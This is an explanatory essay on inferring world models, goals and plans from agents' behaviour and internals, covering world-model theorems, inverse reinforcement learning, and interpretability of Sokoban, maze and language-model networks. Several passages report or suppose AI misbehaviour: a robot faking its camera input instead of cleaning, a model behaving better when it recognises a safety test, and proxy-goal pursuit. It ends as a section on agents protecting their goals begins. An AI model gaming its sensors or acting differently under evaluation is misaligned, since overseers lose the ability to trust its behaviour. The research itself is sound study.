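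Neither *E. coli* nor a thermostat can be given a new goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A language-model agent can, but its environment is neither finite nor fully visible to it. A modeller would also have to show that the agent does reasonably well on long sequences of sub-goals before inferring anything from its bets.

### Agents that randomise or can't see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of these conditions. A randomising robot turns left with some probability instead of always or never, so the modeller looks for the $k$ at which left becomes more likely than right. Cifuentes proves that this works if the failure rate is below ½. With $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.19 at a depth of 51 and 0.013 at a depth of 5,001. These bounds are somewhat worse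 than those for a robot that doesn't randomise.

The limit of ½ comes from the questions. One of the two bets always wins, so a robot that tosses a coin to choose a bet succeeds half the time, provided it then does the pushing. No robot's success rate can exceed 1, so the coin-tosser's failure rate on these questions is never above ½, whatever it knows about the door.

The theorem also holds if the agent can't see which state it is in. This is surprising, because it means the theorem covers even an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent only needs to know which bet is better. After its first move, it can act at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough, and there is no deadline. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

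This extension also depends on stating goals in terms of the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state produces the same observation, an optimal agent needn't know anything about the states. I think goals about observations are more natural for a robot with poor sensors, so we can learn less about real systems from this part of the result than its generality suggests.

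Cifuentes shows that the modeller can use simpler questions, in which the robot bets on one of only two sequences of results, such as one opening or $m$ failures in a row. By comparison, "at most six openings in ten pushes" covers hundreds of sequences. If the door opens with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24. A perfect robot therefore bets on the failures when $m$ is 3 and on the opening when $m$ is 4. These two choices show that the door's probability is between about 0.276 and 0.318. With more such questions, the error falls roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$, and the number of questions grows only in proportion to $n$.

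### Beliefs supplied by an observer

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to far simpler systems. An observer chooses a boundary and a set of good states that the system should stay in. A system is a good regulator if, from some starting points, it and its environment stay in good states forever. The theorem is that the observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them correctly as signals come in, and believing at every step that its goal is satisfied.

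Suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. Heating raises the temperature by one degree per step, and without heating it falls by one. The thermostat turns the heater off when it reads 22 and on when it reads 19. Once it is working, the temperature before each step is 19, 20 or 21 when the heater is on, and 20, 21 or 22 when it is off. The observer treats these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs. When the heater is on and the sensor reads 22, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the temperature is exactly 22. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for "20, 21 or 22", so it loses some of the information from the sensor. The definition allows this, as long as the beliefs never rule out the true state.

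The beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer has to give it the same belief whatever happens, which is roughly that the door is in one of the positions the doorstop can hold. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues use this difference to explain why so many simple robots seem to manage without a model. Under the theorem they do have one, but it may be too trivial to mention.

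They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. This is compatible with the claim that capable agents contain world models, because the two results are about different things. In the thermostat example, the observer supplies the rule that heating adds one degree per step, which would be a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. The thermostat's state supplies only a range for the present temperature.

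The observer can't infer that rule from the thermostat's behaviour, because the same thermostat would work just as well in a room that warmed and cooled by half a degree per step. The observer could therefore interpret it as having beliefs about either room. By contrast, the observer can learn about the sticking door from the policy of a robot that bets well on it. Betting on more than five openings in ten does well if the door opens with probability 0.7, but would succeed less than 5% of the time if the probability were 0.3.

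So the results are compatible, and the contrast suggests a practical check. If a system would do equally well in two different worlds without changing its policy, its success is no evidence that it knows which one it is in. Richens and colleagues' modeller still has to choose the states and actions, and to assume that the robot pursues the goal it was given. If a robot always turned left because it preferred the left-hand corridor, the modeller would get an estimate of 0 for the door. But the modeller can test this assumption, because such a robot would do poorly on the goals.

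### From behaviour to structure

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair (2023) asks how to prove the weakest step in Dovetail's argument, the inference that a system that succeeds in a wide range of worlds contains a model that guides its choices. This is known as the agent structure problem. The obstacle is that a vast table listing the right action for every history could also succeed without containing such a model.

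The theorems about world models allow the agent to be a lookup table. They show that a policy contains certain information, but Richens and colleagues note that this doesn't show the agent uses the information to plan. Their 20-state world has 2,000 transition probabilities to find. With 50 trials per question, a table needs about 100,000 entries to give the right first move for every question, plus 400 to give the action that leads towards each state from each other state. A table that size would fit on any laptop and pass the test, and the modeller could extract an accurate world model from it, although it never plans.

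A limit on size starts to change this. For each transition, the table has 50 entries, which are "right" up to some number of openings and "left" after that. A smaller system could store only the number at which the entries switch, so it would hold 2,000 numbers instead of 100,000 entries. Each number divided by 50 is an estimate of a transition probability, so compressing the table in this case produces a world model in the ordinary sense, a list of how likely each result is.

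The argument is harder to extend to goals in general. The number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no physical table could cover them all, so a system that handles them must calculate its answers from something smaller. That could be a world model with a planner. But a collection of rules of thumb might also be small enough, and might work nearly as well in most situations. To solve the agent structure problem this way, someone would have to show that such collections either fail somewhere or contain a model and a planner.

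A table built from experience also can't explain success on goals that the system never met in training, because it has entries only for situations that came up. A modeller can test whether such a table could explain the system's success by holding some goals back from training. Success on those goals might still come from habits that happen to carry over. The language model that went for useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' mazes may have had such a habit.

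Filling in the table's 100,000 entries correctly by luck is practically impossible, so whoever or whatever wrote them must have had information about the world. If a programmer calculated the entries from a list of probabilities, the model and the planner were in the programmer. A modeller who draws the boundary around the table alone will leave both out, as with the thermostat and its designers.

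## Inferring goals from behaviour

The modeller can recover a world model from the either-or questions about the sticking door only because the modeller has given the robot its goal. With an animal, a firm or a program that somebody else trained, the modeller usually has to infer the goal from behaviour as well.

### What a goal can be about

An agent's goal, like the supposed goal of *E. coli*, may concern the environment, the agent's internal states, its observations or its actions. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger name agents by which of these their goals concern. An agent that values the number of paperclips in the world is environment-based, one that values only its own happiness is internal-based, a game-playing program that values seeing a high score is observation-based, and a robot that only wants to twitch is action-based. Some agents mix these types. A person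 who wants to make the world better but refuses to lie assigns utility to both states of the environment and actions.

Agents of different types can behave identically for a long time. Suppose one cleaning robot values a clean floor and another values a camera image of a clean floor. Both will sweep as long as they know of no other way to get what they value. If they learn that taping a photograph over the lens produces the same image with less effort, the observation-based robot will do that and stop sweeping, while the environment-based robot will carry on. To tell them apart, a modeller therefore has to make sure the robots know about the trick.

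Even then, a modeller can explain the result in more than one way. Xu and Hubinger describe a woman named Alice who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. Her refusal suggests that she cares about the real world, but a utility function over observations predicts the same refusal if it gives a very low value to the experience of entering. They prefer to describe her goal as being about the real world because that description doesn't need this special exception. For a thermostat, a goal about sensor readings and a goal about internal states are equally simple, because each reading goes with exactly one internal state, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either description.

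Behaviour occasionally rules out a type of goal entirely. If the whole environment is a single switch and an agent keeps flipping it back and forth, the agent can't have a lasting preference for one position, because if it did, it would leave the switch there.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the basic version. The modeller knows the states, actions and transition probabilities of a Markov decision process, observes a policy and assumes that it is optimal, then finds the rewards under which no other policy would do better.

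The toy bacterium shows what this involves. Suppose a tumble gives a reward of 0, a step of running up the gradient gives $u$, and a step of running down gives $d$. The modeller sees only that the cell runs when heading up and tumbles when heading down. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy is worth $10u$ to a cell heading up and about $8.2u$ to one heading down. If the cell tumbled once on the way up, it would get only $8.2u$, so running is best there if $u$ is not negative. If it ran one more step on the way down, it would get $d+0.9\cdot 8.2u$. The policy is therefore optimal whenever

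$$u\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad d\le 0.82\,u.$$

The original rewards of 1 and −1 satisfy these conditions. But so do 0 and −1, which would describe a cell that only dislikes going down, and 1 and 0.8, which would describe a cell that likes going down almost as much as going up. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, as they would fit any behaviour.

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. If $u$ and $d$ must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives $u = 1$ and $d = -1$, which happen to be the rewards in the toy model. However, it would have given the same values if the true $d$ had been 0.8.

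Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the zero reward has made the problem look worse than it is, because it doesn't explain the behaviour of maximum-entropy agents, which choose better options more often but not always. With zero reward, such an agent would choose at random, so a zero reward can't explain why a cell nearly always tumbles on the way down.

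Some ambiguity remains even for these agents. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour in one fixed environment leaves two kinds of change to the reward undetectable: any change that affects only situations the agent never encounters, and potential shaping, which adds bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Suppose a robot gets 5 extra points for every step it begins in the kitchen and loses 5 points for every action that puts it there at the start of the next step. Whatever the robot does, its total changes only by the 5 points it gets if it starts out in the kitchen, so its best policy stays the same.

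This matters when the environment changes. Suppose a builder moves a door, so that a left turn in the corridor now leads to the kitchen instead of the bathroom. If the points for each action stay the same, turning left loses no points, so a robot with the extra rule can gain 5 points without losing any, while a robot without the rule has no reason to go to the kitchen.

### Nine choices out of ten

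So far we have assumed that the modeller knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this process the planner and ask what happens when the modeller has to infer it as well as the reward.

Suppose an animal chooses between two doors with a food pellet behind the right-hand one, and picks that door nine times in ten. It may be a noisy maximiser, like the policies used to score goal-directedness. In that case $\beta\Delta=\ln 9$, or about 2.2, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward and $\beta$ is the precision of the animal's choices. Its behaviour determines only this product, so a weak desire for the pellet with precise choices would produce the same behaviour as a strong desire with imprecise ones.

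The animal could also be a noisy minimiser with the opposite reward, which counts the pellet as bad and tends to choose the option it ranks lower. Or it could have a habit of going right nine times in ten, with no reward involved. The table shows how often each description predicts a right turn, including in two new situations, if a second pellet is worth as much as the first.

| Description of the animal | Pellet on the right | Pellet on the left | Two pellets on the right |
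|---|---|---|---|
| Likes pellets, noisy maximiser | 90% | 10% | 99% |
| Dislikes pellets, noisy minimiser | 90% | 10% | 99% |
| Has a habit of going right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Likes the right-hand door itself, noisy maximiser | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Moving the pellet shows whether the animal is responding to food. Adding a second pellet shows how much it is worth compared with the first, but not the scale of the rewards. No experiment with pellets can distinguish the maximiser from the minimiser, because changing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour the same in every situation.

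### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Their main result is that this doesn't work here if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward.

The argument starts with the simplest pair that fits a person's behaviour. Running its planner on its reward produces the person's policy, so a program for the pair needs only a few more lines to describe the policy. A few further lines turn the policy into any of three absurd pairs:

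- a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else

Each of these pairs is therefore almost as short as the simplest one. Negating both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair also adds very little length, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or its opposite.

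The result depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest possible name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the steps above are short. They also conjecture, with qualitative arguments but no proof, that the sensible pair is much longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

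The absurd pairs may be short only because they contain the sensible one. The shortest program for a person's "habits" might compute each choice by running a planner on a reward and then label the result a habit. If so, the theorem shows only that input and output, even with a preference for short programs, don't determine which part of the calculation to call the goal. Something in the person could still correspond to a goal.

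Whether the animal likes pellets or perversely seeks what it dislikes makes no difference to predicting its behaviour, but it is crucial to helping the animal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to an assistant that treats every reward as possible. They show that, whatever policy the assistant followed, some reward would make its loss at least half the largest possible across all policies and rewards.

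### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

Observing an agent in several environments can narrow the range of rewards that would explain its behaviour. Suppose an experimenter changes the toy bacterium's world so that a tumble leaves it heading up only one time in ten. Tumbling on the way down is now optimal only if $d$ is at most $0.47u$, so this bound holds for an agent that knows about the change and still tumbles. If the agent starts running down instead, $d$ is between $0.47u$ and $0.82u$. For a noisy maximiser with known precision, behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. But this only works for agents that adapt. A real *E. coli* would follow the same rule in both worlds, so observing it in the second would not narrow the range any further.

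It also helps to know the planner's limits. If a chess player loses their queen to a trap four moves deep, a modeller who assumes good play might conclude that the player wanted to lose it. If the modeller knows that the player looks only two moves ahead, the loss is not evidence of that. People also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a modeller who allows only for random errors will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite methods that infer preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. The modeller can often read a chess program's search depth in its code, but deciding what counts as a mistake by a person already requires some idea of what that person wanted.

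Interventions such as moving the pellet rule out simple habits, and Kenton and colleagues' checks for agency work in a similar way. They can't rule out a habit that has a separate rule for every situation.

A modeller can also ask people what they want, but their answers are also behaviour, and are informative only if people know their own preferences and report them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. A language model's answers are even harder to interpret, because a model trained on human text could give typical human answers whether or not they describe its own behaviour.

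None of this evidence excludes the noisy minimiser. To exclude it, the modeller has to assume that agents generally don't seek the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want.

### Predicting behaviour in new settings

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that the remaining ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data would serve the intended application equally well. It causes problems in other applications, such as planning in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, address that case by using a centroid, a kind of average, of the rewards that fit. For the toy bacterium with $u=1$, if every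 value of $d$ from −1 to 0.82 counts equally, the average is about −0.09. An average is a sensible compromise, but it depends on which rewards the modeller includes and how the modeller weights them.

Even a modeller who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system maximises a utility the modeller can observe, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the modeller has watched it. They ask which decisions the modeller can rule out after an intervention.

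Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of them do well on B, but only half do well on A. The AI then has to treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The records don't show how the other 60% will respond to the treatments once they take the drug, so the AI could expect B to work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and A for between 20% and 80%. The advantage it sees in B could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Without any data, the range would be −1 to 1, so the AI's past behaviour narrows the range but doesn't rule out either treatment.

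The modeller can do better if the new condition was already common. Suppose 80 patients in 100 already had good blood pressure, and 70 of them did well on B but only 30 on A. Even if the other 20 all did badly on B and well on A, B would work for 70 and A for 50, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of worst-case comparison is the best possible, because if it doesn't rule out a decision, some set of beliefs consistent with the data would lead the AI to prefer that decision. Data from several environments can tighten the limits. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

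Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. The AI may also have learned to pursue a proxy, such as its own measure of health, instead of the utility that the modeller observes. If the proxy registers success at least 90% of the time when the observed utility does, Bellot and colleagues calculate a lower limit of −0.64. If the modeller knows nothing about the relationship between the proxy and the observed utility, the limit is −1, the same as with no data. Because nobody observes the proxy directly, a figure like 90% must come from an assumption or from evidence other than the AI's recorded choices.

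## Looking for plans and goals inside trained networks

A modeller can get evidence about a trained network that is rarely available for an animal or a firm. They can read every weight, and use software to record or change any of the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. They could use this evidence to answer questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a system that acts like a planner contains a plan.

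The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. It multiplies the activations by learned weights to get a score for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose a network has two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "up" and (0, 1) for "right". The scores are 2 and 1, so the probe gives "up". An experimenter can then add twice the weights for "right", which changes the activations to 2 and 3. The probe now gives "right", and the experimenter checks whether the network also goes right.

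That check is necessary because a network may carry information it never uses. The lights on an internet router show when data is passing, but taping over them doesn't slow the connection. A modeller can reasonably claim to have found a part, such as a plan, if a simple method can decode it, changing it changes behaviour as predicted, and the effect holds in new situations.

### A network that plays Sokoban

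In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that plays the game very well. They trained it by rewarding success, but didn't give it a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. The best-studied version has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick.

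Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". A probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so it had 160 weights and little capacity to compute the answer itself. It did far better than a probe that received the raw board. The predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

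They then tried to change the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each type. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random weights.

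| Layer edited | Player's route: probe's weights | Player's route: random weights | Box's route: probe's weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits may sometimes succeed because any disturbance on the short route can send the player the other way. Their success varied widely between sets of random weights. The evidence is therefore clearest for boxes in layer 3, where random edits almost never worked.

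Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test with their own copy of the network, on difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect 49% of the time. Edits that would have trapped a box against a wall often failed, and the success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. The player's direction was also fairly easy to decode, but editing it worked only 7% of the time, or 21% on the more lenient count. At this point, the network seemed to represent the player's route but hardly use it.

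Extra time improves the network's plan. Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave the network 15 more ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan came to match the player's later moves better. They also tested the network at intervals during training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, waiting six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. On levels that the network could solve only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

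The network also sometimes delays without being forced to, walking in a circle without touching a box even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the circles that would have occurred in the first five steps. The researchers also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These versions stood still more often, while the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed roughly constant. Most of the circling therefore seems to give the network time to calculate, though some of it may be accidental.

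### How the network builds its plans

A network can have a plan without searching for it, for instance by refining a single route using rules of thumb. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. They found no sign of this in 2024 and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search.

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, an overlapping team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looked at the network's 96 channels one by one. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has a value for every square. The team found that 59 channels record future routes. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Researchers can read these channels without a probe.

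The weights between the channels show how the network constructs a route:

1. At the start of a level, the network activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these segments a little at each tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They mostly continue in a straight line, and turn when the way ahead is blocked.
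3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a segment and erase it. Another route can then take its place.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, both routes were active at first, but one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights that let the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. This is much closer to search than the 2024 result suggested.

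To test the channels' role, the researchers repeatedly erased the information the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 route channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced the rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

Directly editing the player's channels worked 53% of the time, compared with 21% for edits based on the earlier probe. The probe gave weight to channels that were correlated with the route but didn't cause it. The player's channels also matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, which reduces their average effect. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use some information, because the experimenter may have edited the wrong thing.

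The researchers also found the same mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately. The original network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but strengthening its extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level. This is the strongest case so far of a plan that meets all three parts of the standard.

The kernels also contain part of a world model, since they encode which square a push leads to and that walls block movement. This is direct evidence of the kind of knowledge that, according to theorems, capable agents must have. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. They interpret the route channels as a kind of value function, because targets produce positive values and obstacles negative ones. However, these values omit the real reward's penalty for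 every step. The network selects short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

It is less clear how far the result generalises. The network's layers are laid out like the board, which makes it easy to store a map of future moves. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified version of *Pac-Man*, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

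### Cheese and corners

The Sokoban network had learned to do what its reward encouraged, so its goal was fairly clear. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network whose goal was unclear. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

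The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances to the cheese from the square where the routes diverged. The network's choice therefore depends in part on the layout.

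The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in a layer about halfway through the network, that track the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the crucial square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network towards a chosen part of the maze. But moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

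Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal, but they could equally well represent a belief about where the cheese is. Telling a hungry person that the food is in the kitchen changes where they go without changing what they want. Another of the experiments supports this reading. The researchers recorded the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted it while the network was running. This made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the difference didn't make the network seek cheese more strongly, although one might expect it to if the difference represented desire.

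### Shard theory

Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, had earlier developed shard theory with Quintin Pope. According to this theory, reinforcement strengthens whatever computations led to reward, in the kinds of situation where they did so. The agent ends up with a collection of "shards", influences on behaviour that are active only in some contexts, rather than a single goal. A child who has often enjoyed sweets in the kitchen might acquire an influence towards seeking sweets that is strong in the kitchen and weak at school. In the maze, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese both led to reward, so training could have strengthened both.

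A simple utility function makes a different prediction. Suppose the cheese is worth $c$ and the corner $k$, and each step of delay multiplies the value by $\gamma$. If the cheese is $m$ steps away and the corner $n$, the agent should go for the cheese when

$$\gamma^m c>\gamma^n k.$$

This formula includes only walking distances, so if the cheese is 12 steps away, it shouldn't matter whether it is just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. But if nearby cheese activates a shard, the network should choose the cheese more often when it is just behind a wall. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance predicted the network's choice even after they controlled for walking distance to the cheese.

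This fits shard theory but doesn't establish it. The network might have a single utility function and use straight-line distance as a rough estimate of walking distance. The difference would then be in its planning rather than its goals, the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Similarly, a shard could explain why the language model in Arghal and colleagues' mazes went for useless keys, but so could a mistaken belief that a key might still help.

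Critics object that shard theory is too informal. Without a rule for counting shards or saying when they are active, one can explain any behaviour by adding another shard. Defenders of utility functions can also include the context in the utility, for example by giving cheese a higher value when it is close. But a utility function with a separate clause for each context predicts little about new ones, so this defence removes most of the advantage of using a utility function. Another objection is that the maze network is a poor guide to more capable agents, which might notice conflicts between their shards and resolve them.

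A better test would identify the shards before predicting behaviour. A researcher could find activations that promote cheese-seeking in some mazes, predict which new mazes will trigger them, and check that removing them changes behaviour only in the mazes that do. Mini and colleagues' results are a step toward such a test, but the channels they found seem to track the cheese's location whether or not the network goes to it.

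### Planning ahead in language models

A language model produces one token at a time, but some texts seem to require a plan. Under the strict definition in Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a model plans if it has an internal representation that both causes it to produce a particular word or concept later and shapes the text leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it rather than "a".

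Rhyme is the most studied case. In Anthropic's example couplet, the first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhymes at the line break, before it writes the second line. Suppressing one candidate there and inserting another changed how the second line ended, while the same edit at other positions had no effect.

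Other models may carry the same information without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, with better results on larger models. But editing the activations there had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models continued to depend on the earlier word that the line had to rhyme with. Hanna and Ameisen also found that planning increases with size in Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

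*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) studies a wider range of internal reasoning, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which activation pattern makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that token now or later. They could then see which words the model was likely to use at any point, and replace one word's pattern with another's.

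After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model had "fight" in this form and wrote a line ending in "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", as Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires. This is one example, but the researchers tested the same method on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. For instance, the model answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but answers 6 when the researchers replace the unstated "spider" with "ant". Such replacements produced the appropriate new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

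The same experiments help distinguish a belief from an impulse to say something. Exchanging "France" for "China" appropriately changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Several different calculations therefore use the same representation, as one would expect if it were part of a world model. Across 16 kinds of question, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

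Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on the task. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model answered as if the passage were French when asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to do that. The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to decode in all these tasks. A modeller who tested only the continuation would have wrongly concluded that the representation does nothing.

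This method can also help in judging a model's goals. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active inside the model, and removing them could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This suggests that recognising the test had affected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't identify a lasting goal. The method covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues say it gives an approximate and incomplete picture of the model's reasoning.

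### Whether the parts come apart

An agent needs more than goals and a world model. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas divide agency into goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity. Situational awareness is knowledge of the circumstances, and implementation capacity is the ability to carry out a plan, for example with tools, money or employees. They expect any effective agent to have all four in some form, perhaps thoroughly mixed together.

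The capacities can come from different systems. A route-finding app can plan a journey, but the driver chooses the destination and drives. A patient in a coma may have goals, which a doctor with the other three capacities tries to serve. In a language-model agent, the goal may come from the prompt, most of the planning from the weights, and the means of acting from the surrounding program.

An experimenter can test whether two capacities are separate inside a network by changing one and checking whether the other still works. The Sokoban network's planning is partly separable from its carrying out of plans. The part of the network that turns its internal state into a move accepts only 10 × 10 boards. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with a combination of simple probes, and the rest of the network, unchanged, could then solve some larger levels, including one of 13 × 17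 squares. But it solved only 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions.

The same network's goals and planning are much harder to separate. The kernels that extend a route also carry the positive values from targets and the negative values from obstacles, and the preference for short routes comes from how quickly segments connect. No one has found a separate list of goals that an experimenter could replace without changing the planner. Moving a target gives the network a different destination, but this changes its situation rather than its goals.

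The networks also have parts that don't fit neatly into any of the four categories. The Sokoban network stores its plan from one step to the next, has a mechanism for choosing between routes, and delays moving until its plan has improved. Sonnet 4.5's workspace passes intermediate results to many different calculations. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the workspace's most active contents, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but lost most of its ability to answer questions with an unstated intermediate step.

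Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think planning capacity can in principle exist without goals of its own, since people can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it. They are less sure that developers can build strong general planners without accidentally including a goal. If a planner had its own goal, that goal might distort its plans for many different users in the same direction. A modeller could look for this by keeping the situation fixed, varying the stated goal, and checking whether the plans share a feature that none of those goals explains.

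## Working out whether an agent will keep its goals

A modeller who knows what a system wants today may still be wrong about what it will want next year. People's goals change with age, and a new owner can suddenly change a firm's goals. MacDermott asks how far an agent's goals carry over to its later self and its successors. If the agent can influence this, the answer depends partly on which goals it would choose to have.

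### Why an agent might protect its goals

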